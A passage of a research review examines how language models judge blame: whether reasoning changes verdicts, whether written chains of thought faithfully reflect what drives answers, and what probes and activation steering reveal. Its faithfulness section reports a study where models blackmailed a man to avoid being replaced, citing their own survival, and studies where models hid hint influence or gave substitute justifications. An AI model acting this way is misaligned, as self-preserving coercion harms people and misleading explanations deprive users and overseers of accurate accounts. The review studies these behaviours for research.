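In the kidney stories, reasoning brought the same models' answers closer to people's on one question and moved them slightly further away on another. This may be because reasoning helps when people's answer takes several steps to reach, but not when models and people differ on a principle. To hold B responsible for missing the transplant, a model has to connect the habit to the illness and the illness to the refusal, which it can do while reasoning. Whether a past habit should count against a patient is a question of values, and a model that answers no can use its reasoning to argue for that answer.

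No study has tested this explanation. The box-lifting game would be a good first test, because the models in it could not work through the arithmetic before rating blame. If the explanation is right, letting them do so should bring their ratings much closer to people's.

The effect of reasoning on blame ratings depends on the model, because some models have more room to change than others, and some barely reason even when the setting allows it. More reasoning doesn't guarantee steadier verdicts. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts only slightly more consistent when the question's format changed.

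Whether reasoning seems to bring a model closer to human judgment can depend solely on which people it is compared with. Suppose that members of the public, answering quickly, rate the nurse's blame for the double dose at 8 out of 10, while experts who have studied the case rate it at 5. If a model gives 7 without reasoning and 6 with it, reasoning has moved it towards the experts and away from the public. This may partly explain why step-by-step reasoning improved agreement with the careful judgments of two experts, while the workshop study found that reasoning took models further from human intuitions.

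A close match with people's verdicts doesn't prove that a model's verdict is good. A model that becomes harsher because of unrelated anger is more like people, but it is also less fair. A model that held patients fully responsible for risks they couldn't easily have known about would be closer to the people in the kidney experiment, but its verdicts would be hard to defend. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* takes no side on who should get the kidney, because there is no consensus that a patient's past behaviour should count.

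A more useful test would measure whether reasoning makes verdicts depend more on facts that bear on blame and less on facts that don't. An experimenter could vary the nurse's obligation and the patient's gender, and estimate both effects with reasoning off and on. The forum experiment on gender suggests that reasoning won't remove the bias by itself, since three of its four models reasoned before answering and still favoured women. Running those three models without reasoning would show whether reasoning had made the bias smaller or larger.

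## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

Comparing a model's ratings with thinking mode on and off can't show whether the content of its reasoning changed the verdict. Suppose a model rates the nurse's blame for the double dose at 6 out of 10 with thinking mode off and at 8 with it on. The rating may have risen because the reasoning included an argument that she was careless. But a model that reasons also does more computation before it answers, and that might have raised the rating regardless of what the reasoning contained.

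To test whether the content of the reasoning affects the verdict, an experimenter keeps the story fixed, changes the chain of thought and checks whether the verdict changes. This is easiest with open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves. The experimenter inserts text into the chain of thought, and the model continues as if it had written that text itself.

### Changing one step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure how much less likely a model's original answer becomes when they replace one step of its reasoning:

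influence of step i = ln P(a | q, r) − ln P(a | q, r with step i replaced)

Here q is the question, r is the original reasoning and a is the original answer. The influence is zero if the replacement doesn't change the probability of the original answer, and negative if the replacement makes that answer more likely.

Suppose a model must say whether the nurse or the pharmacist is more to blame. It writes three reasoning steps and then names the nurse, with a probability of 0.80. The table gives invented results for replacing each step.

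| Step replaced | Probability of naming the nurse | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "She misread the chart." | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| "Checking the dose was her job." | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| "She had time to check it." | 0.40 | 0.69 |

An influence of 0.69 means the answer became half as likely. The model cites the nurse's duty, but its verdict hardly depends on that sentence.

Swaroop and colleagues replace a reasoning step with an irrelevant fact on a similar subject, written in the style of the original step. "Checking the dose was her job" might become "Hospitals keep sedatives in locked cabinets." The model then writes the rest of its reasoning again from scratch. In a more conservative version of the test, they keep the later steps unchanged.

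A low score is hard to interpret. Even if replacing the sentence about the nurse's duty doesn't change the verdict, an explanation that cites duty could be faithful, because the model may take the duty from the story or restate it a few sentences later. The score measures whether the verdict depended on that sentence, while a vignette experiment measures whether it depended on the duty itself.

Models often repeat ideas in their reasoning, which makes it hard to test whether any one step affects the verdict. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, probably because the models could recover the answer from other steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by removing a sentence, having the model write the rest again, and repeating this until the idea no longer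 reappears.

They applied this method to a scenario in which models could blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to reveal his affair. The models sometimes wrote sentences that appear to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences barely changed what four models did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, less than a shift in probability from 80% to 75% would produce. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. A model might still act to protect itself without writing that down, so the result shows only that stating the motive had little effect.

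The result also depends on how experimenters edit the text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns, the blackmail rate changed little. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point. Handwritten edits can therefore understate the influence of reasoning, because a model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit the surrounding text.

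Editing the written reasoning can also overstate how much the answer depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had a small Qwen3 model look up chains of made-up facts. Editing a step in the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Changing only the model's internal state at that step, with the text left alone, did so in 76.9%. Editing the text may have additional effects because the model rereads it. Neither experiment involved blame, so it is unknown whether such edits overstate or understate how much blame verdicts depend on the written reasoning.

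### Inserting a whole argument

For *MOREBENCH* (2025), experts in moral philosophy wrote complete arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions in 30 moral dilemmas. The researchers recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for either the same action or the other one. They averaged the results over five trials.

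| Model | Choices changed by an argument for the other action | Choices changed by an argument for the same action |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B (labelled GPT-5 mini in the results) | 84.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3% | 9.6% |

In the description of the experiment, the third model is Qwen3 30B. The GPT-5 mini label is probably a mistake, since the researchers could see only summaries of that model's reasoning.

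The last column is a control, and it shows that replacing a model's reasoning with an expert's prose seldom changes the choice by itself, so the direction of the argument must matter. This is strong evidence that these models don't just write reasoning to justify a choice they have already made.

This result is weaker evidence that the models weighed the reasons. The experts were arguing for a given conclusion, and a model could follow the conclusion without using the argument. Experts also wrote deliberately poor arguments for the same 30 cases, so the researchers could test this by comparing the two sets. If poor arguments changed as many choices as good ones, the models would mostly be following the conclusion.

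*MOREBENCH* concludes that moral reasoning is "moderately faithful", mainly on the basis of a correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.08) between 14 models' scores for reasoning and their scores for final responses. The researchers scored both against experts' criteria for good moral reasoning, so the correlation measures whether models that reason well also answer well. A model could score highly on both and still cite factors that had no effect on its choice.

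The correlation is also fragile. It is only 0.21 without the scores' penalty for long texts. With the penalty, the published scores give a correlation of 0.09 if we leave out the two Claude models, whose final responses were much shorter than the others'. The insertion experiment is much better evidence that reasoning influences choices, but it doesn't establish faithfulness either.

### Factors that work through the reasoning without appearing in it

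A verdict can closely follow the written reasoning even when that reasoning omits a factor that shaped the verdict. Suppose a model writes that a nurse "failed in a basic duty" when the patient is a woman but "made an understandable slip" when the patient is a man, and blames the nurse more in the first case. If an experimenter swapped the two texts, the verdicts would swap too, so the reasoning would pass an insertion test. But the patient's gender determined which text the model wrote, and neither text mentions it.

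Macar and colleagues found this kind of indirect influence in multiple-choice questions. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and selected 40 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Usually, no single sentence accounted for the change. The hint had influenced many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

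An experimenter could use the same method to find out how much of a gender effect passes through the reasoning. The table gives invented blame ratings for the nurse when the story and the reasoning come from different versions.

| | Reasoning from the female-patient version | Reasoning from the male-patient version |
|---|---|---|
| Story with a female patient | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Story with a male patient | 6.8 | 6.0 |

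Gender changes the rating by 1.0 point in total. Changing only the reasoning moves the rating by 0.8, and changing only the story moves it by 0.2, so most of the bias comes through reasoning that never cites gender as a factor. The experimenter would first have to replace words such as "she" and "his" in the reasoning with neutral ones, or the reasoning would contradict the story.

Tests with hints also roughly indicate how often reasoning mentions an influence. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, extending earlier work by Turpin and colleagues to models trained to reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

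Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model and the definition of acknowledgement may also have differed. The definition greatly affects the rate. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, it counted 53.9% of cases with a professor's opinion as acknowledged. Counting any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3%. The models may often have mentioned the professor without acknowledging that the opinion had determined their answer.

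Users often see only the final response, where models acknowledge hints less often than in their thinking text. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. An explanation of blame could therefore omit a factor that the model had considered in its thinking text. Researchers who measure how often models cite gender need to count mentions in the thinking text and the explanation separately.

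These figures don't predict how often reasoning about blame omits gender. A model can discuss a hint as evidence because it suggests an answer, but a patient's gender doesn't suggest one and is easier to leave out.

### Reasons before and after a choice

If a model's reasons cause its choice, it should matter whether the model writes them before or after choosing. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested both orders on 640 trolley problems in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in their members' age, gender, social status and fitness.

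A language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were about consequences, such as saving the most lives, and eight were about duties, such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable. The balance in the next table is the share of reasons about consequences minus the share about duties, so it runs from −1 to 1. The last row shows how often models saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

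| | Reasoning first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all problems | +0.052 | +0.230 |
| Problems about age | +0.364 | +0.576 |
| Problems about gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Saved the larger group | 0.792 | 0.641 |

In Samway and colleagues' study, about 53% of the reasons models wrote before choosing concerned consequences, compared with about 62% in explanations written afterwards. Samway and colleagues conclude that chains of thought favour duties while post-hoc explanations favour consequences, but the averages show only that chains of thought favour duties more than the explanations do. In five of six comparisons, models specially trained to reason also cited consequences more than similar ordinary models that reasoned when asked.

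The choices differed as well, so the two sets of reasons partly explain different decisions. When models chose first, they saved fewer people, even though their explanations referred more to consequences. This can happen because reasons about consequences include a person's future contribution to society, which a model could cite for saving one doctor instead of five criminals. Samway and colleagues suggest that models choosing quickly rely on associations with such groups and then cite benefits to justify the choice.

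They also found that, across models, reasons written before the choice were more closely related to how often a model saved the larger group. They take this as a sign that chains of thought are more faithful, but acknowledge that it doesn't establish causation. We would also expect this pattern if a model already leaned towards a choice and wrote reasoning to suit it.

When a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation disagree, neither necessarily gives the real reason for the choice. Only the chain of thought could have influenced the choice, but it may omit the real cause, and asking for reasoning first can change how the model decides. Madur's finding that ethical labels change more often than verdicts should be read with the same caution. A fair comparison would use problems on which a model makes the same choice whether it explains itself before or after choosing, then test whether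 changing the facts each explanation cites changes the choice.

A model's later explanation may omit reasoning that experimenters know changed its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a reason to leave out an obvious candidate into the models' thinking. The candidate appeared in over 99% of lists without the insertion, but in only 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason.

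They then asked each model why it had left the candidate out. When the inserted reason was plausible, such as political misuse of Einstein's name, the models disclosed it in 14% to 71% of replies. When it was a hatred of humans, they disclosed it in 1% to 18%. When they didn't disclose the inserted reason, they often gave a respectable one, such as wanting a wider range of fields. This may be partly because the models were unlikely to have written the inserted reasons themselves. Choosing scientists for a list is also very different from assigning blame. Still, a user who asks why a model blamed the nurse may get a new justification instead of the reasoning that led to the verdict.

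### High-minded reasons for other kinds of choice

A justification might also fail to fit the choice it accompanies. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in more than 600 responses that 13 models gave to six well-known dilemmas. They classified the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles.

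Language models placed 86% of the responses at the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Some models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, repeatedly gave top-stage arguments alongside choices that the researchers classed at stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and suggest that training has taught models to talk like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them.

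The weak point is the assumption that a choice has a stage. In one of the dilemmas, a man named Heinz must decide whether to save his wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. He might refuse because he is afraid of prison, or because he thinks everyone benefits from respect for property. He might steal it because a life matters more than property, or because he would be lonely without her. Either choice can reflect low-stage or high-stage reasoning. Kohlberg's own interview, as *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) describes it, scores the reasons people give for their decisions. A mismatch between the stage of an argument and the supposed stage of a choice may therefore come from how the choices were classified.

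The ranking of arguments is also disputable. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Kohlberg's higher stages favour principles that people can justify beyond their own group, whereas loyalty and authority depend on particular communities and roles. Someone who cites loyalty to a friend as the reason for keeping a promise may score lower than someone who cites universal rights, even if loyalty really was the reason.

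Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's theory is contested and that their argument could be circular, because training rewards models for the kind of language that defines the top stages, and the models that judged the responses had similar training. Arguments and choices were strongly associated across all the models (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so decoupling was the exception.

The high scores show that impressive moral language is a poor sign of how a model reached its choice. A better test of whether a justification fits would be to change the fact it relies on. If a model says Heinz should steal the drug because life outweighs property, an experimenter could change the drug to one that only clears up a rash. If the model still approved of the theft and gave the same reason, its explanation would not match what drives its verdict, and the experimenter could see this without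 assigning the answer a moral stage.

### When a model should resist its own reasoning

A model that follows every argument placed in its reasoning may still be a poor judge. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into 12 open models' answers to 7,186 problems. They counted a model as faithful on a problem only if it met two conditions. First, its reasoning, explanation and answer had to take the same position or openly justify a change, both with and without the insertion. Second, the insertion had to change the position of either the later reasoning or the answer.

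By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most failures were contradictions after the insertion. For example, a model would continue a flawed argument and then give the right answer without saying what was wrong with the argument. Results were faithful most often for legal decisions (70.2%), compared with 28.1% for mathematics and 24.2% for writing code.

The legal figure is less reassuring than it looks because the published definition counts a model as faithful when it accepts a bad legal argument and reaches the wrong decision. A model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful, because the insertion changed neither its position nor its answer. Han and colleagues suggest that staying consistent is easier in legal problems because they allow several defensible lines of argument. That may also make models easier to mislead, and questions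 of blame are open in the same way. The 80% to 92% of choices that changed in the *MOREBENCH* experiment could likewise reflect how easily the models were persuaded.

Training can change how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Han and colleagues compared two small models trained on example answers, with and without subsequent reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Adding reinforcement learning reduced the share of faithful results from 60.1% to 46.3% in one model and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. They suggest that it rewarded correct answers in the right format, whether or not the reasoning supported them.

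Swaroop and colleagues trained models to rely more on their written reasoning. They replaced steps in the models' reasoning, kept the cases where this made the original answer much less likely, and trained the models on the reasoning that followed the replacement. They also added correct answers to some of these texts to preserve accuracy. On a set of factual yes-or-no questions, replacing a step in Mistral 7B's reasoning typically made the original answer about 7% less likely before training and about half as likely afterward (the average influence of a step rose from 0.07 to 0.72).

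Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral's score on one set of maths problems fell from 50% to 41%, and their error ranges for the two scores don't overlap. A model that relies more on each step of its reasoning may also be more likely to answer wrongly when one step is bad.

They used no moral tasks. For blame, such training might make a verdict depend more on the sentence about the nurse's duty, so an explanation that cited the duty would be more accurate. The training wouldn't reward the model for mentioning the patient's gender. If gender had influenced how the model described the nurse's duty, a closer link between the reasoning and the verdict could even increase gender's effect on the verdict.

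## What models represent internally when they assign blame

As a language model processes a story, each layer of its network produces an internal state for every word or word fragment. A state is a list of numbers that later layers use. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its states contains 4,096 numbers. If the nurse's duty affects a model's verdict, it must do so through these numbers, whether or not the explanation mentions duty.

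### Reading a factor with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a state. To build one for obligation, an experimenter gives a model many stories, labels each by whether the agent had a duty to prevent the harm, and records the model's state at a chosen point in the text. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

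Here z is the state, w·z is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and p is the estimated probability that the agent had a duty. The experimenter then tests the probe on new stories.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a constant of −1.2. The score would be 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 1.0, so the probe's estimated probability of a duty would be 73%.

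Researchers keep probes simple on purpose. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), which used probes to read ethical frameworks from models' internal states, warns that a more complex classifier may learn to compute a property instead of reading it from the state.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model's states, a point *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) makes about probes in general. If a story calls the patient "she", a probe can probably read the patient's gender from those states, even if gender has no effect on the verdict.

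A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes for whether a statement was true, which failed when statements were changed in simple ways, such as by negation. Those probes may have picked up features that correlated with truth in the training examples. Similarly, a probe for obligation might detect words like "supervisor" instead of obligation.

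### Testing use by changing the state

To find out whether a model uses the information, an experimenter can change the state and see whether the verdict changes:

new state = old state + α × v

The direction v is a list of numbers as long as the state, and α sets the strength of the change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to test whether directions for broad moral concerns affect what models output. The direction can be a probe's weights. In the two-number example, adding the weights to the state once gives 2.8 and 1.6, which raises the probe's estimate from 73% to 88%. Subtracting them from the original state instead lowers the estimate to 50%.

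When experimenters shift a model's activations in a direction chosen to change a probe's estimate, the estimate always changes, but the model's verdict may not. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that probes partly rely on directions with little effect on what the model does next. Probes restricted to more influential directions were much more effective for changing models' behaviour and detected concepts nearly as well.

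### Five factors in five small models

Yu and colleagues applied both methods to blame, using the stories from their benchmark and five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model reasoned step by step and then rated responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". The probes took as input the model's internal state just before it produced this word.

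The vignette probes were trained on seven types of event and tested on an eighth. A probe might learn from stories about traffic accidents, drownings and military strikes, among others, and then have to recognise obligation in stories about food allergies. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by memorising plots.

Each probe's score is the average of its accuracy on stories with the factor and its accuracy on stories without it, so guessing scores 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a probe that always answered "intentional" would score about 71%, the share of questions in which the agent acted intentionally.

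Probes for intention and obligation scored close to 90% in the three larger models. To check what the scores meant, Yu and colleagues compared them with three alternatives:

- Probes that they trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed near 50%, so the training procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself.
- Probes that saw only a random compression of each state to 64 numbers generally did worse.
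- Classifiers that saw only short strings of letters from the story did worse than the probes at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smallest.

In the two smallest models, the probes may therefore be reading little more than the story's wording.

### A strict test of influence

To test whether each probe's direction influences the verdict, Yu and colleagues first removed the part of it that the other factors' probes could account for. They then added or subtracted the remainder at one layer, just before the model gave its verdict. In stories about harm, strengthening any of the five factors should raise the verdict, and weakening any of them should lower it.

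If the original verdict was "medium", the question counted as a success only if adding the direction raised the verdict and subtracting it lowered it. Because a "no" could only rise and a "high" could only fall, the experiment tested only adding the direction for "no" and only subtracting it for "high".

The change also had to have a larger effect than two other changes of the same size, one in a random direction and one from a probe with shuffled labels. A factor passed at a given layer if the change succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions in each comparison. With 1,000 questions, it would have to succeed on about 540.

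| Factor | Meaning in the study | How well probes read it | Where it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The agent performed the act deliberately | Close to 90% in the three larger models | All five models, for both responsibility and blame, 60% and 80% of the way through the layers |
| Obligation | The agent had a duty to prevent the harm | Close to 90% in the three larger models | The same as intention |
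| Voluntariness | The agent acted without coercion, orders or strong pressure | Varied between models | Some middle or later layers in all five models |
| Foreknowledge | The agent foresaw the harm or should have | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | Both judgments in the Llama models, but only responsibility in the Qwen models |
| Controllability | The agent had the practical means to prevent the harm | Varied between models | A few isolated layers |

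The number of tests passed depended strongly on layer depth. Five models, five factors and two judgments gave 50 tests at each depth. At 60% of the way through the layers, 33 passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer.

A factor can fail the test and still influence verdicts. A change that shifted the verdict as predicted in 40% of the questions would fail, though an effect that large would matter a great deal. So controllability could still affect some verdicts.

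### How far the results go

The high probe scores don't show that these models represent the difference between harming someone on purpose and by accident, because "intention" in this benchmark means only that the act was deliberate, not that the harm was intended.

The intervention also can't show whether obligation matters only for accidents, as the Path Model predicts. Yu and colleagues combined all the stories in each test and expected more obligation to mean more blame throughout.

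A more serious problem is that the model's state just before the verdict also contains information about the verdict. Deliberate acts tend to receive more blame, so a probe for intention could partly be detecting that the model is about to answer "high". Adding the probe's direction would then raise the verdict regardless of how the model represented the agent's intention. Subtracting the other probes' directions probably removes some of this overlap, but the random and shuffled directions don't test for it. A better control would use a direction that predicts the verdict among stories with the same facts.

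The results from the two smallest models suggest that pushing a model's internal state along the direction for a factor can change its verdict even if the model makes little sensible use of that factor without this intervention. Both models passed the tests for intention and obligation, but when they reasoned step by step, their ranking of who was more to blame had a correlation of only about 0.01 with the experts' ranking.

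Yu and colleagues partly addressed the problem by repeating the experiment at the last word of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. The probes worked slightly better there, with an average score of 73.8% across all models, factors and layers, compared with 71.1% just before the verdict. So the models already represented this information at that point, and the probes weren't just picking it up from the written reasoning.

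Changing the state at this earlier point sometimes changed the verdict too, mainly in the Llama models. These results were less consistent, but they are better evidence that the factors influence the judgment, because the effect had to last through all the reasoning.

### When a bad outcome makes an act seem intentional

A model can also be biased in how it judges intention. People judge a bad side effect to be more intentional than a good one, even when the agent's attitude is the same. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect.

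*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested three families of open models for this effect. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates how intentionally he caused their deaths on a scale from 0 to 10. Half of the 80 stories had a harmful side effect like this one, and the other half had a beneficial one.

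The Knobe effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones. In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same stories, and their averages were 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for beneficial ones, a difference of 3.15.

The researchers compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Each version rated every story 283 times.

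| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Smallest gap after replacing one layer's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

Fine-tuning greatly increased the gap in all three models, and in two smaller models and a larger one. The gap in Gemma 2 27B rose from 0.39 to 6.07, almost twice the human figure. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning produces the effect in these models, because the two versions of each model differ only in that training.

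### Where the bias sits and what removes it

Raimondi and colleagues locate the bias in the middle and later layers. In the fine-tuned models, the average internal states for harmful and beneficial stories differed most in those layers, while the original models' states differed little at any layer. This difference is weak evidence by itself, since the states could differ because some stories are about killing and others about helping.

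In their second experiment, they intervened on the states. They ran the same story through the original and fine-tuned versions of a model, replaced the fine-tuned model's state at one layer with the original model's, and then ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. They repeated this for each layer. The last column of the table gives the result for the layer where the replacement worked best, where the gap nearly disappeared.

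This result shows that the layers after the replacement don't produce the gap by themselves. It doesn't show that the bias sits in a single layer, because each layer builds on the one before, and replacing the state at layer 15 also discards whatever fine-tuning changed in layers 1 to 14. For Llama, one of the layers where replacement worked well was layer 11 of 32, which is earlier than "middle to later".

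The gap could also disappear because the altered model no longer distinguishes well between stories. A model that rated every story 6, for example, would show no Knobe effect. The researchers report the gap after replacement but not the underlying ratings, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

They tested the altered models on four general tests and describe the losses as only around 1%. That is roughly right for the averages, but some individual scores changed much more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, most of the way back to the original model's 42.6%. Replacing the state seems to undo other effects of fine-tuning along with the bias.

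### Why the Knobe effect matters for explanations

Suppose a fine-tuned model blames Bill and explains that he killed the babies intentionally. If the model has a Knobe effect, it judged his act more intentional because the outcome was bad. The explanation may correctly report that intention drove the verdict, but it omits the outcome's influence on the judgment of intention.

Similarly, in the gender experiment, a partner's gender may have changed how hurtful a refusal seemed before it changed the verdict. The Knobe effect is harder to notice because blame is always about something bad. A user who asks only about harmful events never sees the lower rating the same attitude would get if the outcome were good.

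Raimondi and colleagues asked about intention, not blame, so they didn't show that the bias carries over to blame. To test whether it does, an experimenter could keep Bill's knowledge and indifference fixed, vary how bad the side effect is, and ask for ratings of both intention and blame. Blame should rise with the harm anyway, so the experimenter would also need versions that state whether Bill wanted the side effect. If blame rose less steeply with the harm in those versions, part of the original rise would have come from the model's judgment of intention.

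Yu and colleagues' intention probes wouldn't detect the Knobe effect. Bill releases the gadget deliberately whether it kills babies or helps them, so both versions would have the same label.

### Concepts that the reasoning shares with a direct answer

In these experiments, researchers chose the factors in advance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, instead looked at whatever concepts were active inside a model. They asked whether the model uses the same concepts when it writes a chain of thought as when it answers directly, and whether those concepts drive the direct answer.

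They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each state down into a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They recorded which features were active when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, and called those active both times the shared features. They then removed the shared features from the state behind the direct answer:

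Δp = P(original answer) − P(original answer after removing the shared features)

If the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, Δp is 0.60, so the direct answer depended heavily on the shared features. The test included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

LogiQA tests logical reasoning, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy test school science, and GSM8K contains maths word problems. None of these four question sets involved blame or any other moral judgment. The table gives the average Δp over all layers.

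| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

Removing the same number of other features that were active in the direct answer had much less effect, typically between 0.03 and 0.18 on LogiQA. The difference was smaller for Llama, where removing other features had an effect of 0.20 on ARC-Easy. In most models, the shared features mattered most in the middle or later layers.

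The amount of overlap predicted influence poorly. Answers with above-average similarity between the two sets of features were only about 8% more likely than usual to have an above-average Δp. As with probes, finding a concept in a state is weak evidence of how much the answer depends on it.

### Influential concepts that go unmentioned

Wang and colleagues also compared the features with the written reasoning, using automatic descriptions of the features. On one LogiQA question about the decline of Chinese folk art, Gemma 2 9B's reasoning was that folk culture needed protection. Some of the shared features matched this reasoning, such as one for academic terms about cultural heritage. Others didn't appear in it, including one for exam-style text and translations from Chinese. Wang and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought doesn't always mention influential concepts.

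This conclusion rests on a handful of examples, too few to estimate how often explanations leave something out. The experiment removed all the shared features at a layer together, so it can't show how much any one contributed. Leaving "this looks like an exam question" out of an explanation is also fairly harmless, unlike leaving out the patient's gender.

A high Δp doesn't guarantee an honest explanation either, because the measure doesn't account for what the reasoning says. Suppose a feature for the patient's gender drives the verdict both when a model answers directly and when it reasons first. Removing the feature would lower the probability of the verdict, which would raise Δp and make the reasoning look more faithful even if it never mentioned gender. To detect the omission, an experimenter would have to remove the gender feature alone and check whether the reasoning mentions gender.

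### Comparing internal factors with stated reasons

Yu and colleagues link internal factors to verdicts of blame. Their models wrote step-by-step reasoning before each verdict, but the study doesn't compare the reasons they stated with those internal factors. Without that comparison, showing that obligation shifts the verdict doesn't establish whether "she had a duty to check" accurately explains any given verdict.

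Their intervention at the end of the prompt could be the basis for a direct test, in which an experimenter strengthens the direction for obligation before the model starts to reason, then reads both the reasoning and the verdict. If blame rose and the reasoning cited the nurse's duty more often, the explanation would reflect the change. If blame rose but the reasoning called her careless or selfish instead, the explanation would omit the obligation that had changed the verdict.

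Probes could also help when deleting the nurse's duty from a vignette leaves the verdict unchanged. The duty may not have mattered to the verdict, or the model may still have inferred it after the edit. A probe for obligation could help the experimenter distinguish these cases.

The same tests could cover gender, but outside researchers can't run them on most of the systems people use because they can't access those models' internal states. The five models in the blame study are also small, so larger models may handle obligation differently.
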